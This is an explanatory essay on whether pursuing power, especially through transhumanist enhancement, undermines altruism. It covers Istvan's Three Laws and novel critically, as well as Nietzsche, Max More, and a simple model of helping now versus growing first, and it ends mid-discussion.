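# Does seeking greater power undermine a commitment to helping humanity? Transhumanist answers and their critics

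## What power, altruism and enhancement mean here

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and death. Its supporters want people to live far longer, think better and do things that no human body or brain can do now. Some would settle for a long and healthy life, while others say their goal is unlimited power. Most say they want these gains for everyone. Critics doubt that wanting power is compatible with wanting to help, a doubt much older than the technology. They worry that people who seek power may never have cared much about others, or may stop caring once they have it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what someone means by power and by caring.

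### Altruism

Altruism here means caring about the good of others for its own sake, and giving something up to act on that care. Some uses of the word don't require the sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* calls an act altruistic in a weak sense if concern for someone else is at least part of the motive, and in a strong sense if the person acts despite expecting to lose something by it. A driver who slows down near playing children, partly for their sake and partly to avoid prosecution, is altruistic in the weak sense. So is a man who only does what is best for himself, provided that the good he does to others is also among his reasons. Most people would hesitate to call him an altruistic person, because he never gives anything up.

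This matters for transhumanists because much of what they want would benefit them as well as others. Someone who funds research on ageing and hopes to take any resulting drug herself may sincerely want others to have it too. But other people, and perhaps she herself, won't know how much she wants that until there are too few doses for everyone.

Devotion to excellence is different from altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who loves James Joyce's *Ulysses* and wants the skill of reading it to survive, but doesn't care whether its readers' lives go well. A person who wants greater minds to exist because greatness is splendid is in a similar position, though that may be a fine thing to want.

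Psychological egoists hold that altruism does not exist, in which case power has no altruism to undermine. Thomas Hobbes took this view in the seventeenth century, writing that "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). One argument for egoism treats every desire as a kind of hunger, so that a giver really wants the satisfied feeling afterwards. But a parent can want her children to prosper long after her own death, when she will feel nothing. The hunger argument therefore looks weak, though the experimental dispute over egoism continues.

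### Enhancement

Enhancement means raising human capacities by technical means beyond what health requires. It is radical when it takes someone far beyond any human so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives a similar definition, but limits it to biomedical methods. Under that definition, whether a technology counts as enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle, for example, is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

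Some philosophers prefer a broader definition, which counts any change to a person's biology or psychology as enhancement if it raises the chance of a good life. A reviewer writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that this would include ordinary medicine and much of nutrition and academic study. The narrower definition keeps the argument on the cases people dispute.

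On one common account, a healthy person can do what other people of the same age and sex can do. By that standard, a ninety-year-old with the body of a thirty-year-old is well beyond healthy, so stopping ageing is an enhancement, even though doctors would do it and it would prevent many diseases.

Enhancements also tend to improve one capacity at a time. A drug that doubles someone's memory may leave her patience unchanged. Moral enhancement is the proposal to improve people's motives or conduct directly, by technical means. It has drawbacks too, since a person made more altruistic might become worse at looking after herself.

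### Capability and power over others

Answering this question requires distinguishing two meanings of "power". One is capability, the power to do things such as think, live longer or act on the world. The other is power over others, which is control of what other people can do or get. Someone who cures their own ageing gains capability, and if they also control who else may have the cure, they have power over others.

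Political theorists have argued for decades about how the power to do something relates to power over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts Hobbes, for whom power was a person's present means to some future good, with the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power over others as a special case of the power to act, because imposing one's will is one of the things a person may be able to do. Others think the two concepts are fundamentally different.

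A million people can all stop ageing without making one another worse off, but two people cannot both have the final say over who gets the cure. One person can often gain power over others only if somebody else loses it, so a person who seeks such power is already competing with some of the people she might want to help.

The two kinds of power, capability and control, overlap. If exactly one person knows how to stop ageing, she has enormous power over everyone who wants to live, whether or not she wanted it. Some capabilities, such as extra height, are an advantage only while others lack them, whereas a better immune system is good to have even if everyone has one. So we can't assume that only seeking control is dangerous. But evidence about people who command others doesn't automatically apply to people who merely remember more or live longer.

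### A short history of transhumanism

In *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley (2015) proposed that name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species. He compared humans to someone appointed "managing director" of evolution without warning and unable to refuse. Their job was to realise human possibilities as fully as they could. Huxley divided this "cosmic duty" into people's duty to themselves, to realise and enjoy their capacities, and their duty to others, to serve the community, future generations and the advancement of the species. He called the two duties complementary but did not discuss what to do if they conflict.

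Altruism and enhancement can conflict badly. Huxley openly endorsed eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and in the same essay he called for a policy that put the quality of people above their quantity. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Some supporters of eugenics were social progressives who believed they were protecting humanity's future. Transhumanists today condemn those programmes, the obvious example of trying to improve people by exercising power over them.

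The modern movement began separately. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, standing for intelligence, vitality and the drive to improve. Their followers, the Extropians, met at conferences and argued on a mailing list. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More describes the aim as becoming posthuman, by which he means free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and far more capable in body and mind.

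More's Principles of Extropy favour unlimited progress for individuals and for the species. They also oppose authoritarian control and support "decentralization of power and responsibility". So the Extropians wanted as much capability and as little concentrated power over others as possible, and they saw no tension between the two. Helping others is not one of the seven principles in the 2003 version. The closest match is a clause about respect for others, which is a much weaker commitment.

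*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) was an attempt to state what the whole movement shared. Its 22 authors included More and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association that year with David Pearce. In 2009 the association, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a version with eight clauses. One calls for solidarity with "all people around the globe", and the next advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds. The last favours wide personal choice about enhancing oneself. The declaration does not rank these aims, which is probably why people who disagree about much else could sign it.

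The disagreement showed in transhumanists' politics. Libertarian transhumanists, such as the science journalist Ronald Bailey, start from the principle that people own their bodies, and they trust free markets to spread the benefits of enhancement. Some libertarians are ethical egoists, who think people ought to pursue their own interest, so a conflict between power and altruism matters little to them. Egalitarian transhumanists, such as the sociologist James Hughes in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), want governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. Both groups worry about power over others, but libertarians expect the danger to come mainly from the state, and egalitarians from a rich minority that gets the technology first.

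### The ring of Gyges and Lord Acton's letter

Two old texts turn up constantly when people argue that power ruins character. Neither makes quite the claim that people quote it for.

The older one comes from Plato's *Republic* (1930 in Paul Shorey's translation). In book 2, the character Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges the Lydian, who climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked. On this account, people are just only because they cannot get away with injustice.

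Glaucon says he doesn't believe this, and he argues it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it. The theory is also that power reveals character, not that it changes it. The shepherd doesn't become worse after he finds the ring. He does what the theory says everyone already wanted to do. If the theory were true, power could not undermine anyone's goodwill, because nobody would have any. The story is also about justice, in the sense of leaving other people's lives and property alone, which a person can do without being an altruist. It provides no evidence, since Glaucon stipulates what the just man would do.

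Lord Acton's remark about power and corruption is about real people. Acton, an English historian and a Catholic, made it in a letter of 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, who had published a history of the papacy. The letter, which opens *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, is mostly a complaint about historical method. Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, and Acton replied that these same popes had built the Inquisition. He argued that historians should not give popes and kings the benefit of the doubt, and if anything should presume they did wrong: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

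In the next sentence, Acton writes that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have influence and no authority, and that authority makes matters worse. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, people who quote the famous line invariably leave this one out. Acton thought that authority corrupts, but also that the people who reach the top are mostly bad already. He supported this with examples, such as the report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart. A list of rulers' crimes cannot show how much authority corrupted them and how much they were bad to begin with, because it doesn't compare them with themselves before they ruled or with similar people who never did.

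The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text hosted by the online library Eliohs, noticed that the remark could excuse a powerful person as easily as condemn one. If office would have corrupted anybody, the person who happened to hold it looks a little less guilty.

### Four ways that seeking power could defeat altruism

Suppose a doctor called Marta works in a hospital with more patients than she can treat. She wants a better memory, less need for sleep and another hundred working years so that she can cure more people. This could go wrong in at least four quite different ways.

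Selection is the claim that people who seek or win power cared less about others to begin with. Socrates comes near it in book 1 of Plato's *Republic* when he argues that nobody willingly takes on other people's troubles by holding office, so rulers must be paid. If most doctors who apply for enhancement want status and only a few want what Marta wants, then her application is some evidence against her, however sincere she is. A hospital that gives the places to whoever pushes hardest could make the problem worse. On this account, enhancement doesn't change Marta, and she is either one of the exceptions or someone who never cared as much as she said.

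The corruption claim is that having power makes a person care less about others. In this case, Marta starts out as good as she seems. She gets the enhancements, and after some years she finds her patients slow and a bit tiresome. She stops asking what they want, because she usually knows better and they have no way to make her listen. Detecting corruption requires comparing a person with her earlier self, or comparing people who received power by chance with people who did not, as some psychology experiments do.

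Displacement is the claim that power sought as a means becomes an end in itself. A man may, for example, want money for what it buys and come to want having it more than spending it. Marta puts off seeing patients to train for the enhancements, then to raise funds, then to win a seat on the committee that controls the funds. Each step makes sense, since a more capable Marta could cure more people later. But then someone offers to cure more patients than she ever could, on condition that she give up the seat, and she refuses. This can happen even to someone who never gains any power, because striving for power is enough to cause it. She may still feel as warmly towards her patients as she ever did. Displacement is also hard for others to spot, because someone who is still sensibly investing in her own capability behaves much like someone who has forgotten what it was for.

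The last way is for Marta to rank power first among her aims, which requires no change in her and no defect in her feelings. The extreme form is strict priority, in which a lower aim counts only when the options are equal on every higher one. Suppose one option gives her 101 units of capability and cures nobody, and another gives her 100 units and cures a million people. Under strict priority she takes the first, however many people the second would cure, because she compares cures only when the options tie on capability, and real options almost never tie exactly. If she instead gave capability a heavy weight, counting one unit as worth a thousand cures, she would take the second option. The transhumanist Zoltan Istvan's Three Laws, which put survival first, power second and everything else of value third, have the strict form.

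A ranking like this may do little harm for a long time, since many things that make Marta more capable also help her patients. But it overrides her altruism whenever becoming more capable conflicts with helping them. This follows from the ranking itself and requires no claim about her psychology.

People often move from one of these claims to another without the evidence to support it. If a survey found that hospital directors care less about patients than ward doctors do, selection, corruption or displacement could each explain the result. Records showing that the future directors had cared less even as students would favour selection, but leave open whether the job made them any worse. If the hospital instead chose its directors by lot and they grew colder in office, that would be good evidence of corruption, but it wouldn't show what sort of person would have applied. And if Marta ranks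 power strictly first, proof that power makes people kinder wouldn't help her patients much, since she would still act on her kindness only when choosing between options that gave her equal power.

Selection and corruption also call for different remedies. Careful screening of applicants helps against selection but does nothing for a good candidate whom the job will corrupt. Term limits make some sense against corruption, but they are awkward to apply to an enhanced memory or a longer life, because Marta can't hand these to a successor when her term ends.

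## Zoltan Istvan's case for putting power first

Few transhumanists have ranked power above the good of other people as openly as Zoltan Istvan did in his self-published 2013 novel, *The Transhumanist Wager*. Istvan, an American journalist who had worked for the National Geographic Channel, founded the US Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for president as its candidate in 2016. In the novel he calls his system Teleological Egocentric Functionalism. It holds, roughly, that people should pursue their own survival and power and value everything else, including other people, by how well it serves that goal.

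The novel's hero is Jethro Knights, who wants to live forever. In its near-future America, Christian terrorists are killing transhumanists and the government has outlawed their research. Jethro builds a floating city-state called Transhumania, defeats the countries that attack it and brings the rest of the planet under its rule. Along the way, his missiles destroy the Vatican and kill the Pope. In *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, the transhumanist Giulio Prisco called the book a page-turner but found Jethro's approach alienating. Istvan told Prisco that he mainly wanted to draw young readers away from fantasy and into science.

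Istvan has said that Jethro arguably goes too far. But in 2014 he set out the book's central rules in an article under his own name, as Micah Redding (2014) noted when replying to it in *Relational Transhumanism*. We can therefore attribute the rules to Istvan as well as Jethro, but not the missiles.

### The wager

The novel takes its name from a choice that Istvan thinks everybody faces. His argument has four steps:

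1. People who love life will want to live for as long as possible.
2. Nobody can know whether they will go on existing after they die.
3. Doing nothing won't improve anyone's odds, since it seems that everyone dies eventually.
4. So the reasonable thing is to use science to try not to die in the first place.

There is a good deal to be said for this, even from an altruist's point of view. People can't help anyone after they die, so a doctor who lives longer can treat more patients. Death is also a very large problem. Benedikter, Siepmann and McIntosh, in *Zoltan Istvan's "Teleological Egocentric Functionalism"*, quote a column in which Istvan says that about 150,000 people die each day, most of them from ageing and disease. Someone who helped to stop ageing purely to save herself could still do more good than most people who set out to do good. Loving life also seems to commit people to doing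 something to preserve it, just as someone who loves a garden will probably water it.

All of that supports putting a lot of effort into staying alive, but the four steps don't establish Jethro's much stronger conclusion that any choice that doesn't safeguard, extend and improve one's life "is a betrayal of that life". A woman who loves her life may still run into a burning house for her son, and it would be odd to conclude that she hadn't really loved it. The fact that the dead can't help anyone doesn't support his conclusion either. It makes survival valuable as a means of helping, so it gives no reason to avoid risking death when taking the risk would help more.

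David Wood, who has chaired discussions of the novel for the group London Futurists, compares the argument to Pascal's wager in his blog post *A muscular new kid on the block* (dw2, 2013). Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should cultivate belief in God because the possible reward was an infinitely happy life. Critics have long replied that there are many possible gods, who might reward different behaviour. This objection is weaker against Istvan's argument, because ordinary evidence can show which treatments extend life.

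Infinite rewards cause trouble for Istvan too. If an endless life is infinitely valuable, then even a tiny improvement in Jethro's chance of one outweighs any finite good he could do. But everyone else could have an endless life as well, and a tiny improvement in a stranger's chance would be worth just as much. The wager favours Jethro's own life only if his life already counts for more than the stranger's, and the four steps don't show that it does.

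### From survival to omnipotence

Jethro calls himself an "omnipotender", someone who contends for omnipotence. The novel defines this as a person who wants "as much power and advancement as he could achieve". The first step is to escape biological limits and become permanently conscious. Survival presumably leads to the pursuit of power because diseases, accidents, other people and anything else a person can't control might kill him, so a perfectly safe life would require control over everything.

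However, Jethro wants power for more than protection. His ultimate goal is "a universal dictatorship", or at least a draw with everything and everyone. In *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle finds elements of Bolshevism in the novel. In a longer attack on the same blog, *Betting Against The Transhumanist Wager*, he argues that survival is merely Jethro's stepping stone to a fantasy of power.

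Istvan's Three Laws of Transhumanism rank a transhumanist's aims. The First Law requires transhumanists to safeguard their own existence "above all else". The Second requires them to "strive to achieve omnipotence as expediently as possible", so long as this doesn't conflict with the First. The Third requires them to "safeguard value in the universe", so long as this conflicts with neither of the others. The form recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but Asimov's robots protect humans first and themselves last.

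Read literally, this is a strict priority. Suppose Jethro has Transhumania's computers for one night and could use them in four ways:

| Use of the night | Chance that he survives the year | His power (arbitrary units) | Strangers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve his own security | 99.0001% | 100 | 0 |
| Sharpen his own memory | 99% | 100.1 | 0 |
| Design a vaccine | 99% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Merge with an experimental machine | 98.9999% | 10,000 | 0 |

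The laws rank these options in the order of the table. Sharpening his memory ranks above designing the vaccine because it makes him a tenth of a percent more powerful, and it would still rank higher even if the vaccine saved a billion people.

The laws restrict the pursuit of power almost as much. Jethro must refuse the merger, which would make him a hundred times more powerful, because it raises his risk of dying by one in a million. An omnipotender who strictly obeyed the First Law would be extremely timid, whereas Jethro sails round the world alone, reports from a war zone and fights governments everywhere. He could reply that he will certainly die if nobody stops ageing, so a dangerous war for the freedom to do research improves his overall chances of survival, though this defence is harder to apply to his solo voyage.

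Read less literally, the First Law requires only a decent chance of survival, say 98%. All four options then satisfy it, and Jethro takes the merger. But the memory upgrade still ranks above the vaccine, because the Second Law sets no similar threshold for power, so he must keep preferring more until he is omnipotent.

The Third Law would decide between options that were exactly equal on survival and power, such as two vaccines that each took Jethro a night to make and won him the same gratitude. It would also decide between options whose difference in power was too small for him to detect. If he couldn't detect a difference of a tenth of a percent, he would treat the memory upgrade and the vaccine as tied, and he would make the vaccine. But as he enhanced his intelligence, he could detect smaller differences and would find fewer ties, so the Third Law would decide fewer and fewer of his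 choices.

The Third Law could also take effect once Jethro is omnipotent and can't die, because he would have nothing left to gain under the first two laws and could spend eternity doing good. On this reading, the laws only postpone altruism. But Istvan himself argued against becoming omnipotent in a 2015 column that Benedikter and colleagues quote. He reasons that values require choice and that an all-powerful being would have no choices left to make, so achieving omnipotence "is literally the act of suicide". If he is right, the First Law forbids the last step of the Second, and Jethro never reaches the point where the Third could take effect.

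"Value in the universe" may not mean the good of other people. Early in the novel, Jethro looks people in the eye and often doesn't see "anything of utility" in them. Under a rule called the Humanicide Formula, anyone who ultimately hampers the transhuman cause "should be eliminated", although Searle finds it unclear whether Jethro wrote the rule or his enemies made it up.

### If everyone followed the laws

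Istvan offers the laws to transhumanists in general, but at most one person can ever become omnipotent. If Jethro has complete power over a rival, the rival can't have complete power over Jethro. Among a thousand equally matched contenders, each has at most a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Benedikter and colleagues ask how a majority of people could reach omnipotence without coming into conflict, which is impossible if only one person can reach it.

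This problem arises with omnipotence but not with most enhancements, such as an end to ageing. Somebody who can do anything can also control everyone else, so a person who seeks unlimited capability is seeking power over others, even if she doesn't want to rule them.

The contenders also threaten one another's lives. Each knows that the others want power over him, so the First Law gives him a reason to strike first. A sensible contender might offer a truce, since a fight to the finish would probably kill him. Jethro's willingness to settle for a draw suggests that he sees this. But the Second Law would require a contender to break the truce as soon as he safely could. Thomas Hobbes started from much the same fear of death and concluded that people should give up their power to a common ruler, whereas Jethro wants to be that ruler himself.

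An egoist can answer that he meant these laws only for himself. That is consistent, but then he shouldn't publish them. He may need allies at first, as Jethro needs the scientists of Transhumania, but allies who take the laws seriously will later become his rivals.

Istvan described a contest of this kind in a 2015 column for Motherboard, Vice's technology magazine. Earlier that year he had argued that nations should do all they could to develop AI, because whichever got there first would probably rule the world indefinitely. In the Motherboard column he asked who would get to merge with the AI once it existed. A government might reserve this for its own citizens, the very rich or party officials, and a company might try to patent the process. He predicted that the first person or group to merge would "do whatever is necessary" to stop others from gaining as much. He called this the Singularity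 Disparity, using "singularity" to mean the point at which a human mind enormously increases its intelligence by merging with technology, and said it was how an omnipotender thinks. He added that if he was right and technology kept improving rapidly, the person who would become the leading omnipotender on Earth was already alive.

Istvan wrote that he was "not trying to argue" that any of this was good or bad. His forecast depends heavily on what the first person is like. Someone who followed the Three Laws would certainly try to shut the others out, but someone who cared about the others might not, unless she expected them to attack her. Istvan also allowed that there might be many singularities, with minds spreading over "a million Earths". In that case, he saw little wrong with one nation going first.

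The column ends less calmly, with Istvan asking how the people still on Earth could protect themselves from someone who had gone through the singularity and decided to enslave them or get rid of them. He has no easy answer. The question makes him "frown upon" the singularity, just as he frowns upon an omnipotent God, because he dislikes any one entity or group "having that much possible power over another". This is hard to reconcile with recommending the Second Law, since every transhumanist who obeys it is trying to become such an entity. His unease makes more sense for someone who expects to lose the race, as nearly everyone would.

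### Jethro's wife and Jethro's critics

Jethro loves his wife, Zoe Bach, a physician and more spiritual transhumanist who tells him that his methods don't feel right. When his enemy, the preacher Reverend Belinas, interrogates him, Jethro admits that he would kill Zoe "a thousand times over to reach my goals". Late in the book he states the general principle that a transhumanist "has no immediate concern for others", including family and humanity, and cares only about keeping and increasing power.

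The word "immediate" allows for some indirect concern. As Benedikter and colleagues explain the system, an aspiring omnipotender still depends on other people's knowledge and inspiration, and can be happy in their company. But Transhumania forces out anyone who loses their value to others or stands in the way of its goals. Jethro may therefore love Zoe sincerely and still disregard that love when it conflicts with a higher aim. He ranks his aims this way before he has much power, so he isn't an example of power corrupting someone.

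Prisco calls the result "far too militant and devoid of compassion". He expects Jethro to defend the missile strikes as retaliation in a war that other countries started, and to point out that Transhumania warned people to leave the targets. He finds it much harder to accept that Jethro regards other people as expendable and would be willing to commit genocide.

Chris T. Armstrong (2013), in *Book Review*, loves the novel and defends it by pointing to its setting. In the story, governments have declared war on transhumanists, and people are killing and imprisoning them simply for doing their work. Jethro has also suffered a terrible personal loss. Armstrong argues that Jethro's authoritarian conduct shows how transhumanists might behave under attack, and that in normal times they just want to develop technology for anyone who wants to use it. He doesn't claim that the circumstances justify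 everything Jethro does, but he suspects that many readers are reacting to Jethro's blunt speeches more than to his actions.

This is a fair defence of some of the violence, but the laws contain no exception for peacetime. Searle's page references also count against it, because on page 12 Jethro fails to see any use in people, and on page 53 his essay endorses "whatever means necessary", well before Transhumania exists for anyone to attack. Armstrong himself admits that the words "above all else" could strain any transhumanist's willingness to follow the First Law consistently.

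Prisco and Armstrong both compare Jethro to John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). Rand believed that people should live for their own sake and that altruism was a moral mistake. Galt leads inventors and industrialists away from a hostile society to a hidden valley, much as Jethro takes scientists to Transhumania. Benedikter and colleagues also see a parallel in the violence, and read Rand as justifying the murder of the helpless. That seems unfair, because she held that nobody may be the first to use force, and Galt refuses when the government offers to make him economic dictator.

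The difference matters because Rand believed that rational people's interests don't conflict, so each could pursue their own without sacrificing anybody. Her belief may be too optimistic about ordinary life, but it isn't contradictory there. It can't be true of people who all want omnipotence. Prisco, who has some sympathy for libertarian ideas, thinks several of the measures Transhumania imposes on the world after its victory are fascist rather than libertarian.

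Some critics argue that Jethro's selfishness would not serve even his own goals. Searle says that Istvan has probably shortened his readers' lives by threatening nearly every community on Earth, because research on ageing needs money and political support from the people he antagonises. Searle imagines a transhumanist in Saudi Arabia who burns his books to protect his family. He also points out that public health, which he accuses Istvan of disdaining, has so far extended lifespans more than advanced medicine has.

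Redding argues more generally that life depends on relationships at every level and that very different partners, such as John Lennon and Paul McCartney, achieve things together that neither would alone. He concludes that a value system that ignores this can't lead to a truly transhumanist future.

These are good reasons for a selfish person to cooperate, and Jethro partly accepts them. He says of the outside world that "we want to convince them, not dictate them", since outsiders may turn out to be useful. But these reasons don't give him a reason to care about other people, and they get weaker as he gets stronger. An omnipotent being would need no partners. Redding knows that Istvan hopes for complete self-sufficiency, and he answers that diversity has proved better than uniformity over 3.6 billion years of life. But all of that life could die and needed things from other creatures, so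 its history is weak evidence about a being that couldn't die and needed nothing from others.

Benedikter and colleagues propose dropping the word "Egocentric" from the name. They note that longer lives and better minds could also allow people to "care longer and better for others". The change would keep the technology, remove the ranking that causes the trouble, and bring Istvan closer to other transhumanists, whose shared declaration includes the well-being of all sentient beings. A reviewer for the IEET observed in 2014 that Jethro defines transhumanism in a quite particular way, and that by using the name he invites scrutiny from real transhumanists.

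### Istvan's later politics

Istvan moved some way in that direction during his presidential campaign. He distanced himself from Jethro's philosophy and methods, and in January 2015 he wrote that one of his central aims was "to do the most good for the greatest amount of people". Anyone who held that aim consistently would have to put the Third Law first. His policies also differed from Jethro's. Transhumania abolishes public pensions and welfare, whereas Istvan supported free education and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

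Istvan's support for a basic income is weaker evidence of altruism than it looks. When he argued for it in 2015, he warned that without some such scheme, mass unemployment could lead to revolution. He thought the rich would rather give up some of their money than live as "despised rulers" in a ruined society. An omnipotender could accept that argument without caring about the poor. His writing about children that year is better evidence. He conceded that technology for enhancing them would be unfair to families who couldn't afford it, and called for programmes that would entitle every child to benefit.

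Istvan has since sought office as a Libertarian, a Republican and, from 2025, a Democrat. He entered the 2026 race for governor of California with a promise to work on a permanent basic income from his first day in office. His campaign's *Issues* page also promised laws to protect ordinary people from the effects of AI, and a humanoid robot for every home in the state. He withdrew before the primary because he wasn't competitive. *Zoltan Istvan*, a podcast episode from January 2026 (Prakash, 2026), presents him as still in favour of merging with machines.

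Istvan's view of the race to build AI has changed the most. In early 2015 he wanted nations to do all they could to win it. By 2025, when BeInCrypto interviewed him for *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI's Critical Threat to Humanity*, he wanted the United States, China and Russia to agree on safeguards, though he thought this unlikely. He called it "a scary thing" that only billionaires own AI, and said the greatest challenge was to avoid creating a superintelligence that people couldn't control. He had expressed a similar fear at the end of his Vice column, but now he proposed a policy to address it.

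Neither the interview nor the campaign page mentions the Three Laws, so Istvan may have abandoned them or only stopped campaigning on them. Benedikter and colleagues had asked in 2015 whether an egocentric should become president, given that the job is to act in a nation's interest, and a candidate who wanted votes had good reason to avoid sounding like one.

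## Gaining power in order to help, and sharing it widely

Istvan's laws rank power above helping people, but most transhumanists don't, and many deny that the two aims conflict at all. Their three main arguments are that a more capable person can do more good, that a richer person can give a lot away without missing it, and that if everybody can have a capability, nobody gains power over others by having it. Each could be true even if the others were false, and they fail in different circumstances.

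### Max More's benevolence

In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) treats benevolence as a virtue that should guide people's dealings with one another. He describes it as a disposition to help, and denies that it involves acting "under obligation to sacrifice personal interests". A self-interested person could accept most of his reasons for it. He argues that acting for mutual benefit tends to work because people's interests are intertwined, and that a benevolent character is more resilient than a cynical one and more likely to get a friendly response.

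More distrusts the wish to improve other people. He thinks it is better to work mainly on ourselves and to influence others by example and argument, because controlling people is dangerous. He rules out coercing competent adults except in self-protection, even when it would be for everyone's good. He agrees with Acton that "coercive power corrupts" and concludes that the law must bind the people who make and enforce it.

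Someone who followed More's principles would be a good neighbour and nothing like Jethro Knights. But the conflict between power and altruism disappears partly because More requires so little altruism. Suppose an extropian can spend her savings either on improving her memory or on medical treatment for forty strangers who could never repay her. Mutual benefit gives her no reason to choose the strangers. Her disposition to help gives her some reason, but More doesn't say how strong that disposition has to be, so she could choose the memory nearly every time without clearly breaking any of his principles.

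### Giving as an overflow of strength

More also draws on Friedrich Nietzsche to explain why powerful people would help. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that transhumanism only superficially resembles Nietzsche's thought, since transhumanists care about everyone's welfare. Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the posthuman is fundamentally similar to Nietzsche's "overhuman", the higher type he wanted to surpass man. More (2010), in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, agreed with Sorgner and added that Nietzsche had certainly influenced transhumanism directly, because he had influenced More himself.

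More doesn't think transhumanists have to be Nietzscheans. A utilitarian transhumanist, who wants the greatest total well-being, must regard uplifting others as an obligation. A Nietzschean transhumanist has no such obligation, but may uplift people anyway as "an expression of overflowing personal power or well-being or health". More thinks there are also sound practical reasons to uplift everyone, at least for people who don't believe one person's gain is always another's loss.

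The idea of overflow does come from Nietzsche. In *The Bestowing Virtue*, a chapter of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra praises disciples who gather all the riches they can into their souls so that these can flow out again as gifts of love. He calls this selfishness healthy, unlike the hungry and thieving kind. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that the noble man helps the unfortunate from an impulse that comes from "the super-abundance of power", and scarcely out of pity.

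If this is right, people give more as they gain power, so power strengthens altruism rather than undermining it. The claim is probably at least partly true. People who are ill, exhausted or frightened often have little to spare for anyone else, and someone who enjoys giving will probably keep it up longer than someone who resents it.

But the unfortunate would be unwise to rely on Nietzsche's noble man, who believes he has duties only to his equals and may treat everyone below him as he pleases. A healthy aristocracy, Nietzsche writes, accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of "a legion of individuals", who become slaves and instruments for its sake. Even on his account, abundance doesn't reliably make people generous. Once an aristocracy's enemies are gone and it has more than enough of everything, its old discipline breaks down, and splendid individuals appear alongside "seemingly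 exploding egoisms" that accept no limit.

Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, thinks Bostrom was right to keep his distance from Nietzsche. Nietzsche despised people who tried to improve the human condition, and he thought universal altruism would take the greatness out of existence. He also considered most people too insignificant to deserve immortality, which conflicts with the transhumanist aim of offering everyone a cure for ageing.

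More answers that transhumanists borrow from Nietzsche selectively, and that Nietzsche, who opposed philosophical systems, could hardly object. That seems fair, and it means More need not accept Nietzsche's views on slavery. But the ideas he borrows don't settle whom the strong will help, or how much. Giving to express one's strength may not be altruism either, since someone with that motive might be just as happy building a monument that nobody needs. Zarathustra's disciples come closer to altruism because they give out of love.

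### Growing first and helping later

Marta, the doctor who wants to be enhanced for her patients' sake, argues that she could do more for them later. She doesn't need Nietzsche's philosophy to make that argument.

Suppose she can do one unit of good today, or invest the same resources in her own capability, which grows by 7% a year. After 20 years she could do 1.07²⁰ = 3.87 units of good. But suppose there is also a chance *p* each year that she loses her commitment permanently. If she waits *t* years, the help she can expect to give is

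$$E = \left(1.07 \times (1 - p)\right)^t$$

If *p* is 5%, she has a 36% chance of still being committed after 20 years, and the expected help is 1.39 units, so waiting beats helping now. If *p* is 10%, the chance falls to 12% and the expected help to 0.47 units, less than half of what she could do today. The break-even value of *p* is about 6.5% a year, at which the risk of lapsing cancels the growth.

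Even the favourable case is uncomfortable. If a thousand doctors like Marta followed this plan with a 5% risk, about 640 would never help anyone, and the average would look good only because the other 360 did so much good.

The calculation assumes that help given now doesn't grow, that a lapsed altruist gives nothing, and that the risk is the same every year. All three are doubtful. A patient whom Marta cures today may go on to support a family or cure other people. Someone who loses her zeal may still give a little. And people who have kept a commitment for years are probably less likely to drop it. The table shows how much changing each assumption affects the result.

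| Assumption | Help from waiting 20 years, per unit from helping now (5% yearly risk) | The same with a 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| Help given now grows by 3% a year | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| A lapsed altruist still gives a fifth as much | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| The risk halves after five years | 2.05 | 1.06 |

So the answer depends heavily on how often committed people lapse, and on what they do afterwards. The most useful data come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Of 69 people who attended one of its retreats in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, or roughly 2.6% a year. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out. The rate was much higher, at 18% a year, in a sample of 22 people who were giving about a tenth of their income or doing something equivalent. Only eight were still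 at that level five years later. Both samples are small and rely partly on what acquaintances knew about the people in them.

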